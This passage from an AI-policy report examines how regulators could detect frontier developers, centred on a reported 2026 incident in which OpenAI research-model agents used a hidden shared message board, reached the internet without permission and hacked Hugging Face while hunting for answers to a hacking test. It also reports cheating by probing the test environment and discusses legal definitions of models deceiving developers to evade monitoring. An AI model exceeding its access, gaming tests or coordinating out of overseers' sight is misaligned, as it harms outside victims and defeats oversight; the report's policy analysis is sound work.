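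If a revenue test doesn't cover DeepSeek, the government can still easily find and test the company's published models, but it loses the reports it could otherwise require about incidents, internal use and unpublished models.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI, a company that governments already knew well. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company used only internally was mainly responsible. The model's agents had been leaving notes for each other on a shared server for software packages. They later reached the internet without permission and broke into other companies' systems while looking for answers to a hacking test.

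| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using the message board, and internet access that OpenAI hadn't allowed |
| 4–5 July | OpenAI's security staff | An outage on the package server, which agents had overloaded |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent system had broken into its network |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's own systems |
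| 20 July | OpenAI | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |

The people who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the message board was. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and let the tests resume. Agents had a new message board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

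Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July, but it didn't know whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggests that the attackers had used either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model. It doesn't list an unreleased model escaping from a developer's own tests as a possibility.

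OpenAI discovered partly by chance that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline based on a talk by OpenAI. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, it asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials that its own investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the attack, and OpenAI then realized its agents' role. It disclosed that role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

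Measuring training compute would have given little warning. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released publicly that same month. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, though in a smaller role. A compute measure would probably have put both models in the same category without revealing how OpenAI was running its tests.

Those practices mattered a great deal. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see what they could do, and agents that were supposed to work alone could all reach the same server. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI later found that attempts to cheat by probing the test environment had become more common during one of the model's training runs. This supports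 Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that regulators need to know how a company operates as well as what its models can do.

The later investigation also depended on the company. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organization, for an independent analysis, but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the signs in late May and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. A government investigator with legal powers could have set a wider scope.

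### Incident reports as a trigger

Laws that require incident reports would help only if they covered events like this one. California gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovery to report a "critical safety incident", and Illinois will allow 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred. Both require notice within 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

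The two laws define critical safety incidents narrowly and in the same way. Two of the four kinds require a death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth occurs when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

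Since nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale from the Hugging Face attack, only the last kind seems likely to apply. OpenAI's agents clearly got around its controls, but lawyers could still argue over whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether the attack showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Faster reporting wouldn't have solved the main problem either. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it, well within both deadlines, but the attack had already been over for a week. Under a duty to report any unauthorized internet access by an agent, a government could have learned about the problem in late May, roughly six weeks before the attack began. But such a broad duty would produce many reports of trivial events, so a regulator would need staff who could recognize the important ones.

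California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a victim can alert the state even if the developer does not. California and Illinois protect certain employees who report serious dangers, but the team that saw the first signs in May may not have understood them well enough to report them.

A government should be careful about comparing developers by the number of incidents they report. A developer with excellent monitoring may report ten incidents while a careless one reports none because it never noticed its own. Heavy penalties for each report would also give developers a reason to monitor their systems less closely.

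### Finding a developer nobody knows about

Most of these signals identify companies that officials could already name. Revenue and spending tests work only while the largest spenders build the most capable models. The same is true of the compute and energy tracking that *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes. As developers learn to build dangerous models more cheaply, these tests will miss more of those models, as will a fixed compute threshold.

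A membership rule has the same difficulty. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, describes a self-regulatory body for AI that is under consideration in the US executive branch. Its rules would bind all frontier developers, but someone would still have to decide which developers count as frontier and find them.

Suppose a small company trains a dangerous model with 10^25 FLOP, has no customers and keeps the model to itself. With no customers and a chip rental bill of around $7 million, it would not meet a revenue, user or $1 billion spending test. Officials might notice its chip use if cloud companies had to report customers renting that much computing power, although the same reports would include many ordinary businesses. A test based on the share of its research done by AI would not help officials find it, because they would have to know about the company before they could ask for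 that figure.

An incident could reveal that such a model exists, but not necessarily who owns it. Hugging Face had records of thousands of actions and still didn't know who was responsible until OpenAI contacted it. If the attack had come from an unknown company that said nothing, investigators would have had to trace it through rented servers and stolen accounts. They might have succeeded, but only after the harm had been done.

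A government project is even harder to find with these tests, because it may have no revenue or public users and its budget can be secret. Illinois defines a "person" by listing individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups, so a government laboratory probably isn't a developer under its law. Both California and Illinois exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A foreign government can ignore a state's reporting rules. Chip purchases and large data centers may still reveal its project, and an attack on outsiders might lead investigators back to it. But a careful project could avoid causing any incident until its government chose to use the model.
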